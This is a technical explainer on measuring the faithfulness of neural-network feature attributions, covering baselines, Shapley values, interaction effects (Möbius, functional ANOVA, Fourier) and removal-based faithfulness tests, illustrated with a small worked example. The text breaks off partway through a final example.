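# Faithfulness of feature attributions for neural networks, and how training affects it

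## Feature attributions and what makes them faithful

A feature attribution explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score. The scores may belong to pixels in a photograph, words in a film review, or entries such as income and length of credit history in a loan application. The network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training sets so that inputs lead to the desired outputs. Even someone with access to the weights cannot tell by reading them why a particular applicant got a particular result. Attributions are among the most common attempts to explain individual results like this.

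An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores describe what the network does. This matters most where people act on the scores. US law requires lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a Wells Fargo procedure that uses attributions to choose those reasons. If the scores misdescribe the network, a refused applicant may try to fix the wrong thing.

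How can we tell whether attribution scores are faithful? Are explanations that record the effects of single features and small groups of features more faithful than gradients, which measure a network's response to tiny changes in its input? Do training choices such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input or network, make attributions more faithful by changing how the network combines features?

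### From a network to a list of scores

A feature is one unit of the input that can receive a score. The user chooses the unit, which can be a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word or a whole sentence. The Wells Fargo procedure groups related measures, such as several aspects of credit history, into one factor, because the lender has to give applicants reasons they can understand. The output being explained has to be a single number. For an image classifier, it is usually the score or probability of the class that needs explaining.

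To measure what a feature contributes, we need a version of the input without it. Most networks expect an input of a fixed shape, so we can't simply remove the feature. The usual solution is masking, which replaces the feature with a stand-in value called the baseline. Common baselines are zero and the feature's average over the data, and some language models have a special mask token for this purpose. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 replaces it with the baseline.

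The value function gives the network's output for every possible mask of one input. With d features there are 2^d masks, so twenty features give more than a million outputs. An attribution summarizes these outputs in d scores. Many methods satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one.

The choice of baseline can change a feature's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product x1·x2 with both features equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), a standard method called Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. Against a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. Both results are correct. In the second case, x1 scores 0 because it has the same value in the baseline and the input.

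Masking can also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a photograph with a grey rectangle in the middle. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the output on such an input reflects how the network extrapolates, and may have little to do with the feature's ordinary role. They address this by training their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in words replaced by a mask token, so masked words are a normal part of its input.

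### An example with three features

A very small function is enough to show what gets lost on the way from a value function to a list of scores. Let

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3,

where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when masked. Its value function has eight entries:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
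| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 3 with every feature present and 0 with every feature masked, so the scores in an efficient attribution must sum to 3. The feature x1 should clearly get 1, because it adds 1 whichever other features are present. The remaining 2 is harder to divide, because x2 and x3 produce it only together.

Masking x2 in the full input reduces the output from 3 to 1, a loss of 2. Masking only x3 also loses 2, and masking only x1 loses 1. The resulting scores of 1, 2 and 2 for x1, x2 and x3 add up to 5 because they count the joint contribution of x2 and x3 twice. If we instead start from the fully masked input and restore one feature at a time, each on its own, the gains are 1, 0 and 0, which leave out the joint contribution.

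Splitting the 2 points equally between x2 and x3 gives scores of 1, 1 and 1, which again add up to the right total. But x1 and x2 now have the same score, although x1 contributes the same amount whatever the other inputs are and x2 contributes nothing without x3. Recording that difference requires another number for the pair x2 and x3, called an interaction effect, which a plain attribution does not include.

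### Gradients, removal and surrogates

Gradient saliency scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. It takes little compute, since one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for every feature. Integrated Gradients, also a gradient method, averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Madsen and colleagues point out that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent, which is a large change, but the derivative is a good guide to that only if the network is close to linear over the whole distance.

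Removal methods make the large change directly, by masking features and recording how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods of this kind and sorts them by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they turn the results into a score per feature. The simplest, occlusion, masks one feature at a time and gives scores of 1, 2 and 2 in the example above. SHAP, among the most widely used, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It scores a feature by how much the output rises when that feature is restored, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the features. In the example, restoring x2 raises the output by 2 if x3 is already there, which is the case in half of the orders, and by 0 otherwise. The Shapley value therefore splits the 2 equally, giving x2 and x3 a score of 1 each.

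A fitted surrogate is a simple function that approximates the network's outputs on masked versions of one input. It is usually a constant plus one coefficient for each feature present, and the coefficients serve as the attribution. LIME and KernelSHAP both work this way. KernelSHAP weights the masks so that the coefficients exactly equal the Shapley values if the fit covers every mask. Covert and colleagues also count both as removal methods because they start from masked inputs. One advantage of a surrogate is that its errors are visible. For example, with all eight rows of the table weighted equally, the best fit of this form is −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3, which is off by 0.5 on every row.

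### Faithful, plausible, stable, correct

Most later work relies on the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the program may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to be suspicious.

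Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and it produces crisp, attractive outlines of the object in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until all the weights were random. The plain gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not. The outlines also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A map could therefore trace a bird convincingly and still carry no information about how the network recognised birds.

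An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful to the model. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type of model, that was good at recognising horses. Its heatmaps put most of their weight on the lower left corner of the picture, where there was no horse. In about a fifth of the horse photographs, that corner contained a tag naming the picture's source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The same team found that a neural network trained on the same collection recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of padding at the edges of the image, and its output shifted strongly when they padded the images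 differently. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports a more recent example, in which a classifier built on CLIP, a large image model, owed part of its accuracy to a logo in the lower left corner.

A faithful map can look wrong to a person, and training a network to produce better-looking maps can make them less faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted items of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and, in one version, added a coloured square in the corner whose colour nearly always matched the type of clothing. Networks learned to use the square, and maps that highlighted it could score very well on faithfulness. The team then retrained the networks with additional objectives, some of which rewarded maps for concentrating on the clothing. With all the objectives combined, the maps moved onto the clothing and the network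 relied on the clothing more, but the maps' faithfulness scores fell. The researchers think this is probably because the maps shifted toward the clothing more than the network's reliance did. Across the study, objectives that acted directly on the maps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, and accuracy on images without a reliable shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using artificial images let the team know where the shortcut was, but it limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. For text models, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) similarly found no consistent relation between how well attributions matched human reasons and how well researchers could recover the internal circuits behind the outputs.

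Stability is a separate property. An attribution method is stable if a slight change to the input that barely alters the output also barely alters the scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured it as the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a small neighbourhood around the input. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were strikingly different.

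Attribution maps that change sharply between nearby inputs are sometimes unfaithful, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. But an unstable map can also be faithful. A network can give two nearby inputs the same output while its sensitivities differ sharply between them, and a faithful account of those sensitivities would have to differ too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should include such erratic dependences depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants them included, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon wants them left out. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. *φ-Table* (2025) cites work in which smoothing or robust training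 made attributions less sensitive without necessarily keeping them faithful. Instability is therefore a reason to investigate further, but neither stability nor instability settles whether an attribution is faithful.

A faithful explanation can explain a wrong answer. If a network classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the image, a faithful attribution gives the snow high scores. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against testing faithfulness with human-supplied labels, since those labels reflect what the network should have done.

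### Why faithfulness is hard to check

There is no record of the reasons for a network's output to check an explanation against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore concludes that researchers have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary from one task or model to the next. Human judges cannot solve this problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

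Researchers can change a network's input and observe the effect on its output. Madsen and colleagues use such interventions to define faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within some tolerance, how the output responds to a change in the input. Validity requires the changed inputs to be of a kind the network was trained on, because otherwise the test measures its behaviour on strange inputs. Many common tests check only for agreement.

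Even a perfectly executed test does not settle what the scores are supposed to predict. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the same list of scores can be read as a forecast of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the few features that matter. They prove that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the function f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 outputs 3 when every input is 1. Suppose one explanation of this output names x1 as the most important feature and another names x2. Masking x1 lowers the output by 1 and masking x2 lowers it by 2, so a test that removes the named feature favours x2. Keeping only x1 leaves an output of 1 and keeping only x2 leaves 0, so a test that retains the named feature favours x1. Both tests are accurate about the function, but they disagree because "important" can mean that the output depends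 on the feature or that the feature can contribute to the output by itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, which will make it inaccurate on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough to be useful for a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not for one that answers questions.

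## Interaction effects and their order

The example in section 1, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, needs an extra number for the pair x2 and x3. Researchers compute such numbers in at least four ways. All four define the interaction of a group of features as what remains of their joint effect after we subtract the effects of smaller groups. They differ in which versions of the input they compare, so the same network can have a large interaction under one definition and none under another.

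The order of an interaction usually means the number of features involved. A main effect comes from one feature alone, so it has order 1, and the interaction of x2 and x3 has order 2. Some papers use the word in a different sense, which has caused confusion.

### Möbius effects

Write v(T) for the network's output when the features in the group T are present and all the others are masked. The Möbius effect of a group S is

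I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The subsets include S itself and the empty group ∅. For a single feature, the formula reduces to v({i}) − v(∅), the change from restoring that feature to a fully masked input. For a pair, it gives v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

In the running example, the effect of {1} is 1 − 0 = 1, and the effect of {2,3} is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. All other groups have an effect of 0. For example, the effect of {1,2,3} is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, because the effects of {1} and {2,3} already add up to the output of 3 on the full input.

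Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, interpret it as a logical AND, because masking any member of a group removes the group's effect. In their example, a network recognises objects from clouds of 3D points. On motorbikes, the light and the front wheel together usually raised the network's output, while the front wheel, middle frame and back frame together usually lowered it.

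Möbius effects lose no information, because adding up the effects of all groups whose members are all present gives the exact output on every masked input. This makes them a good way to account for a single output, but d features have 2^d effects, as many as the value function has values.

### How the Shapley value divides interactions

The Shapley value, which section 1 described as an average over orders of restoring the features, has a simpler form in terms of Möbius effects. Each group's effect is split equally among its members:

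φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every group S that contains i.

In the example, x2 and x3 each get half of the effect of {2,3}, which gives the scores (1, 1, 1) again.

The other two lists of scores in section 1 differ only in how they assign the same Möbius effects to features. In (1, 0, 0), the members of a group get none of the group's interaction, and in (1, 2, 2), each member gets all of it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls these pure and full effects, and calls intermediate measures such as the Shapley value partial effects.

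Splitting an interaction between features discards information. The function x1 + x2 + x3 has no interactions, yet its Shapley values on the same input are also (1, 1, 1), so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether masking x2 would lower the output by 1 or 2.

### The functional ANOVA

A Möbius effect compares one input with one baseline. The functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, describes a function over a whole distribution of inputs. It writes the function as a constant plus a part for each feature, a part for each pair, and so on:

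f(x) = f∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

A function can be split into main effects and interactions in infinitely many ways unless we add a condition. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading this can be. For example, x1 + x2 + x1·x2 equals (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 1, but the first formula appears to have two main effects and an interaction, while the second appears to have only an interaction.

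The condition that settles the matter is orthogonality. For each group S, each smaller group T inside S, and each function g of the features in T,

∫ f_S(x_S) · g(x_T) · p(x) dx = 0,

where p is the probability density of the inputs. This means that if we know only some of the features in S, our best prediction of f_S is always zero. Anything that a smaller group can explain therefore belongs to the smaller group. If x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has a variance of 3, and the interaction holds exactly a third of it, whichever formula we started from.

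Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition by moving averages out of interactions and into main effects. Suppose that all eight masks in the running example are equally likely. The term 2·x2·x3 has this table of values:

| | x3 = 0 | x3 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 2 |

The bottom row averages 1. Subtracting this average leaves −1 and 1 in the row, and the average moves to the main effect of x2. The columns now average −½ and ½, and these averages move to the main effect of x3. The remaining interaction is ½ when x2 and x3 are both present or both masked, and −½ when only one is present. After the averages of the main effects move to the constant, the function is the sum of a constant of 1, main effects of x1 − ½, x2 − ½ and x3 − ½, and this interaction.

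Each of the four parts that vary has a variance of 0.25, so the total variance is 1. First-order effects account for 0.75 of it, although the formula for f has only one term with a single feature. On average, x2 has an effect by itself because x3 is present half of the time.

When the features are independent, the variances add up in this way, and each part is given by the alternating sum for Möbius effects with an average output in place of v(T). Hoeffding published this result in 1948. When the features are dependent, each group's part is orthogonal only to the parts of the smaller groups inside it. The main effects of two correlated features can then overlap, so the variance no longer divides neatly by order, and Hoeffding's formula does not isolate the interactions.

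A unique decomposition still exists under mild conditions, but until recently no one had an explicit description of its parts for continuous, dependent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) provides one, which reduces the computation to estimating coefficients from data. Its theorem requires the features' density to stay above some positive minimum everywhere in their range. This rules out data in which some combinations of values never occur, such as housing data, since a house cannot have more bedrooms than rooms.

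### The Fourier form

The Boolean Fourier transform applies the same idea to masks. Let χ_i be −1 if feature i is present and +1 if it is masked, and let χ_S be the product of χ_i over the features in S. Every value function is a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way. The weight F(S) is the average of v·χ_S over all 2^d masks. For the running example, this gives

f = 1 − ½χ1 − ½χ2 − ½χ3 + ½χ23.

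These are the parts of the functional ANOVA we just computed, in a different notation. The squares of the coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance, which is 1, and the three coefficients of order 1 contribute 0.75.

The additive surrogate from section 1, −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3, is the Fourier sum without its last term. It is off by 0.5 on every mask, which is the size of the missing coefficient. It explains 75% of the variance over random masks (R² = 0.75).

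Fourier coefficients convert to Möbius effects by the formula

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over every group T that contains S.

For {2,3}, this is 4 × ½ = 2. For {2}, it is −2 × (−½ + ½) = 0. The two sets of numbers for the running example are:

| Group | Möbius effect | Fourier coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | −½ |
| {2} | 0 | −½ |
| {3} | 0 | −½ |
| {2,3} | 2 | ½ |
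| any other | 0 | 0 |

The table shows x2 with no main effect in one column and a main effect in the other. The Möbius effect measures what x2 adds when everything else is masked, which is nothing. The Fourier coefficient reflects what x2 adds on average over all masks, which is 1. (The coefficient is −½ because χ2 falls by 2 when x2 goes from masked to present.)

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, derive a similar formula for the Shapley value:

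φ(i) = −2 · Σ F(S) / |S|, summed over the groups S that contain i and have an odd number of features.

The coefficients of groups with an even number of features do not affect the Shapley values. Changing the coefficient of χ23 from ½ to any other number would leave the Shapley values in the example at (1, 1, 1). A network can therefore have arbitrarily strong interactions between pairs, measured this way, that do not affect its Shapley values.

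The main practical advantage of the Fourier form is that small errors stay small. The functions χ_S are orthonormal, meaning that the average product of any two different ones over all masks is 0, and the average square of each is 1. If each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, most of the error cancels in a Fourier coefficient, because the coefficient is an average over all the masks. With the same errors, a Möbius effect for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs without averaging them, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.32, which could easily hide the effect. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm built on Möbius effects failed in practice because it amplified noise. For this reason, SPEX fits the Fourier form, from which Möbius effects are easy to compute afterwards. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues,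 2025), does the same.

### Pairs in a context, and the other meaning of "order"

The fourth definition concerns only pairs of features. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, explain it with a face classifier. If the presence of the nose raises the importance of the mouth by 0.1, then 0.1 is the interaction between the nose and the mouth. The answer may depend on which other parts of the face are visible. For features i and j and a context S of other features, the interaction is

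Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

Averaging this over all contexts with exactly m features gives I^(m)(i, j), the interaction of the pair at context size m. Researchers can use it to find how much of the rest of the input must be present before the two features interact. They can estimate the average from a sample of contexts, which makes the measure practical for inputs with many features.

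Papers that use this measure call m the order, so "high-order interaction" may mean a joint effect of many features in one paper and, in another, a joint effect of two features when many others are present.

The same function can have very different orders under these meanings. In the running example, the interaction of x2 and x3 is 2 at context size 0 and also at context size 1, when x1 is present. If a hundred irrelevant features were added to the input, the interaction would be 2 at every context size up to 101. By the context meaning, the function would then have interactions of order 101, although no group of more than two features has an interaction effect.

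For the product x1·x2·x3, whose only Möbius effect has order 3, the interaction of x1 and x2 is 0 at context size 0 and 1 at context size 1. With more features in the input, it would rise in equal steps as the context grew, because a larger random context is more likely to include x3. In general, Δv(i, j, S) is the sum of the Möbius effects of all groups that contain i and j and otherwise only features from S. The measure therefore does not show whether a large value in a large context comes from the pair itself, from one large group, or from many groups of different sizes.

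The two meanings of "order" explain an apparent contradiction between papers that share two authors. Ren and colleagues tested three language models, including LLaMA-7B, on reading-comprehension questions and found that Möbius effects of large groups were usually close to zero. Deng and colleagues found strong "high-order" interactions in image classifiers, but weak ones at middle context sizes. The papers used different models and data, but both findings could hold even for a single network. A result about large contexts is weak evidence about whether an explanation made of small groups will be accurate.

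Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that the average of I^(m)(i, j) over all context sizes m is the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs. This index equals the sum of the Möbius effects of all groups containing both features, each divided by one less than the size of the group. For x2 and x3 in the running example, the index is 2 / 1 = 2.

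### Two difficult cases

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is present, and 0 otherwise. Its Fourier form over equally likely masks is ½ − ½χ12, so it has no main effects. Restoring x1 raises the output if x2 is masked and lowers it by the same amount if x2 is present, so its average effect is 0. The best additive surrogate is therefore a constant, with an R² of 0. On the full input, both Shapley values are 0, although masking either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

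The Möbius effects of XOR are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair. So XOR has main effects if we measure them from a fully masked input, since either feature alone turns the output on. The familiar statement that XOR has no main effects is true only if we average each feature's effect over the values of the other feature.

Lengerich and colleagues point out that, when all four combinations of two binary features are equally likely, AND and OR are both XOR with main effects added. Their interaction parts have the same size and opposite signs. Even with a correct functional ANOVA interaction, we therefore need the main effects to identify the rule a network has learned.

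Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show how two words can reverse each other's effect. Masking "never" changes a sentiment classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which looks odd because either word alone is more likely to appear in a bad review.

As a made-up example, suppose the score is 0 with both words masked, −1 with only one present, and +1 with both. The Möbius effects are −1 for each word and 3 for the pair. The Shapley value gives each word −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive because each word's half of the interaction outweighs its own negative effect. These values add up to the change in output, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that "fails" is a positive word for this classifier. The interaction accounts for 82% of the variance over random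 masks, so an additive explanation would miss most of what the classifier does with the two words.

### Interactions depend on the distribution and the baseline

Whether the product x1·x2 is a pure interaction depends on the data. It is one if x1 and x2 are independent and have mean zero, because the product then averages zero whatever the value of either variable alone. Otherwise, main effects can explain part of the product's variance, as Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) warn in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*.

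If x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, main effects explain 64% of the variance of their product. When x1 is far from 0, x2 tends to have the same sign, so x1² alone is a fair predictor of the product. At a correlation of 1, the product equals x1², and no interaction is left.

The same thing happens to XOR even when its inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose x1 is present half of the time and x2 is present 95% of the time, independently. The function is then nearly the same as "x1 is masked", and the main effect of x1 accounts for 81% of the variance. The network has not changed in either case. An interaction depends on both the function and the input distribution, so a claim that a network relies mostly on low-order effects is incomplete without the distribution.

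For a single input, the baseline plays the role of the distribution. The Möbius effects of x1·x2 at the point (1, 1) depend on the baseline, just as the Integrated Gradients scores in section 1 did. With the baseline (0, 0), the pair has an effect of 1 and neither feature has a main effect. With the baseline (1, 0), x2 has a main effect of 1 and the pair has no effect. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general rule that, for a baseline (b1, b2), the interaction is (x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2).

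They also compare fixed baselines with two ways of averaging over the data. The marginal version replaces masked features with values drawn from the data without regard to the features that are present. The conditional version draws only values that fit the features that are present, which avoids unrealistic inputs but can create interactions in a function that has none.

Suppose the function is x1 + x2, with the same correlated normal features as above, both equal to 1. In the conditional version, when only x1 is present, the conditional expectation of x2 is 0.5, so the output is 1.5. The same holds when only x2 is present. The output is 2 with both present and 0 with neither, so the Möbius effect of the pair is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1. This negative effect comes from the information the two features share, not from how the function combines them. The functional ANOVA with the orthogonality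 condition gives no interaction here.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that the best baseline is the one that produces the simplest explanation. They consider the function w·(p − 2)·(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4. With the baseline (2, 3), the only nonzero Möbius effect is w, for the pair, and the Shapley values are 0.5w each. With the baseline (1, 1), there are four effects: 2w for the empty group, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q, so changing only the baseline reverses the sign of p's attribution.

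They prove that if a function is a single product of this kind and m of its features have the wrong baseline, the explanation can contain up to 2^m separate effects. Most of these are of lower order than the real one, so a poor baseline can make a function appear to rely on small groups of features when it does not.

The researchers then measured how much of the original effects remained after masking, plus any new effects it introduced. Lower scores are better. On images of handwritten digits, an all-zero baseline scored 1.17 and the average pixel value scored 0.30. On small colour photographs, zero did better than the average, scoring 0.66 against 0.80. The baselines they learned from the network scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs. Their method looks for baselines that weaken the effects, so it was likely to do well on this test.

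The argument from simplicity is convincing for a product with a known zero point, such as (2, 3) in the paper's example. A trained network has no such point built in, and the baseline that gives the shortest explanation may not match what people mean by a missing word or image patch. The experiment does show that the usual baselines, zero and the average, can leave many effects in place or add new ones, and that neither is reliably better.

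## Testing faithfulness by removing features

A removal test masks features that an explanation singles out and checks whether the network's output changes as the scores imply. There are many such tests, and two of them disagree in the example in section 1.

In the formulas below, N is the set of all d features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, φ(i) is the score of feature i, and S_k is the set of the k highest-scoring features. N ∖ S is the set of features not in S.

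### Masking features in order of their scores

The deletion test masks the highest-scoring feature, records the output, masks the next one as well, and continues until no features remain. The result is

Deletion = Σ v(N ∖ S_k), summed over k = 1 to d.

A low value is good, because masking important features first should make the output fall early. The insertion test starts from the fully masked input and restores features from the highest score down:

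Insertion = Σ v(S_k), summed over k = 1 to d.

A high value is good here. Many papers divide these sums by the number of steps, which does not affect the ranking of explanations, and call the result the area under the curve.

For the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 with all features present, three orders give these results:

| Order | Outputs while masking | Deletion | Outputs while restoring | Insertion |
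| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 5 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 |

The last order has the best deletion value and the worst insertion value. It is also an odd description of the function, since it puts x2 first and x3 last although they play identical roles. Its deletion value is best because x3 has no effect once x2 is masked, so masking x1 next lowers the output more.

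Some researchers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this for image classifiers, using zero as the baseline for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. In the table, the difference is 3 for every order, so the combined score cannot distinguish the orders. The Fourier form from section 2 explains why. At each step, the difference is the model's output with only a group of features present, minus its output with only the other features present. Swapping present and masked features reverses the sign of every χ_i but leaves the product of any two unchanged. If both curves use the same baseline, the pair terms cancel, so the combined score ignores the Fourier coefficients of pairs, as Shapley values do.

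The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, measures the fall in output over the first L steps of deletion:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [v(N) − v(N ∖ S_k)], summed over k = 0 to L.

When L = d, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) ranks explanations exactly as deletion does, except that higher values are better. Samek and colleagues introduced it for image heatmaps, treating squares of 9 × 9 pixels as the features and filling them with random values.

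Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text, where an explanation often consists of a few selected words rather than a full list of scores. For a selected set R,

Comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N ∖ R),

Sufficiency = v(N) − v(R).

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because masking the words that matter should lower the output, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should support it. Researchers can also compute both for a list of scores by selecting the top k features and averaging the results over several values of k. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over the top one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones, partly to avoid nearly empty inputs.

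These two tests gave conflicting results for the running example in section 1. If an explanation is limited to one feature, x1 is the worst choice for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency.

### Checking the sizes of the scores

The tests above use the scores only to put features in order. Other tests compare the numbers themselves with changes in the output.

The simplest masks each feature alone and computes the correlation between the scores and the drops:

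corr( φ(i), v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}) ), taken over all features i.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, use one such test, the faithfulness estimate, on 32 datasets. The estimate ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores and the drops rise and fall together. A related test, faithfulness correlation, masks random groups of features of a fixed size and compares each drop with the sum of the group's scores.

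Infidelity measures the gap between the predicted and actual changes instead of their correlation. If I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses,

Infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

When the perturbation I masks a group S of features whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0, φ·I is the sum of the attribution scores in S. An infidelity of 0 means the scores exactly predict every change in the model's output.

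Random-mask R² asks how well an explanation predicts the output on masked inputs in general. Let g(M) be the output that the explanation predicts for the mask M, which is a constant plus the effects of all the features and groups present. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (v(M) − g(M))² / Σ (v(M) − v̄)²,

where both sums run over randomly drawn masks and v̄ is the average output over them. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse. Unless stated otherwise, each feature has an even chance of being present. If researchers fit g to some masks, they need to compute R² on different ones, because a flexible g can match the masks it was fitted to and fail on others.

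The table below shows the results of these tests for the three lists of scores from section 1. R² is calculated using the scores as coefficients and the constant that fits best.

| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Correlation, masking one feature | Correlation, masking two | Infidelity, masking one | Infidelity, all masks | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2, 2), from masking each feature | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
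| (1, 0, 0), from restoring each feature | −1 | 1 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values | none | none | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Masking two features at a time instead of one changes the correlation from 1 to −1. Masking x2 and x3 together lowers the output by 2, but masking x1 with either of them lowers it by 3, so x1 now looks like the most important feature. The Shapley values are all equal, so their correlation with any other quantity is undefined, but they do best on the tests that cover all masks.

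R² applies equally to explanations with interactions, which is a practical advantage over the other tests. Adding the effect of the pair x2 and x3 to the explanation raises R² to 1. However, a typical random mask hides half of the input, so a high R² may be weak evidence that the explanation is accurate for small changes to the original.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compute an R² on real inputs instead of artificial, masked ones. For each feature, they average a method's scores at each value of the feature, which gives a curve. They then add up the curves and check how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. They fit only a constant, because a more flexible fit could recover information that the explanation does not contain. The result evaluates a method over a whole dataset and does not show whether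 a particular explanation is faithful.

One study tested six quality measures by deliberately damaging explanations and checking which measures detected the damage. Infidelity did not detect permuted explanations, a serious weakness in a measure meant to detect wrong scores.

### How often the tests disagree

The OR function shows another way for a test to mislead. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is present, and that x3 adds a further 0.1:

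f = OR(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3.

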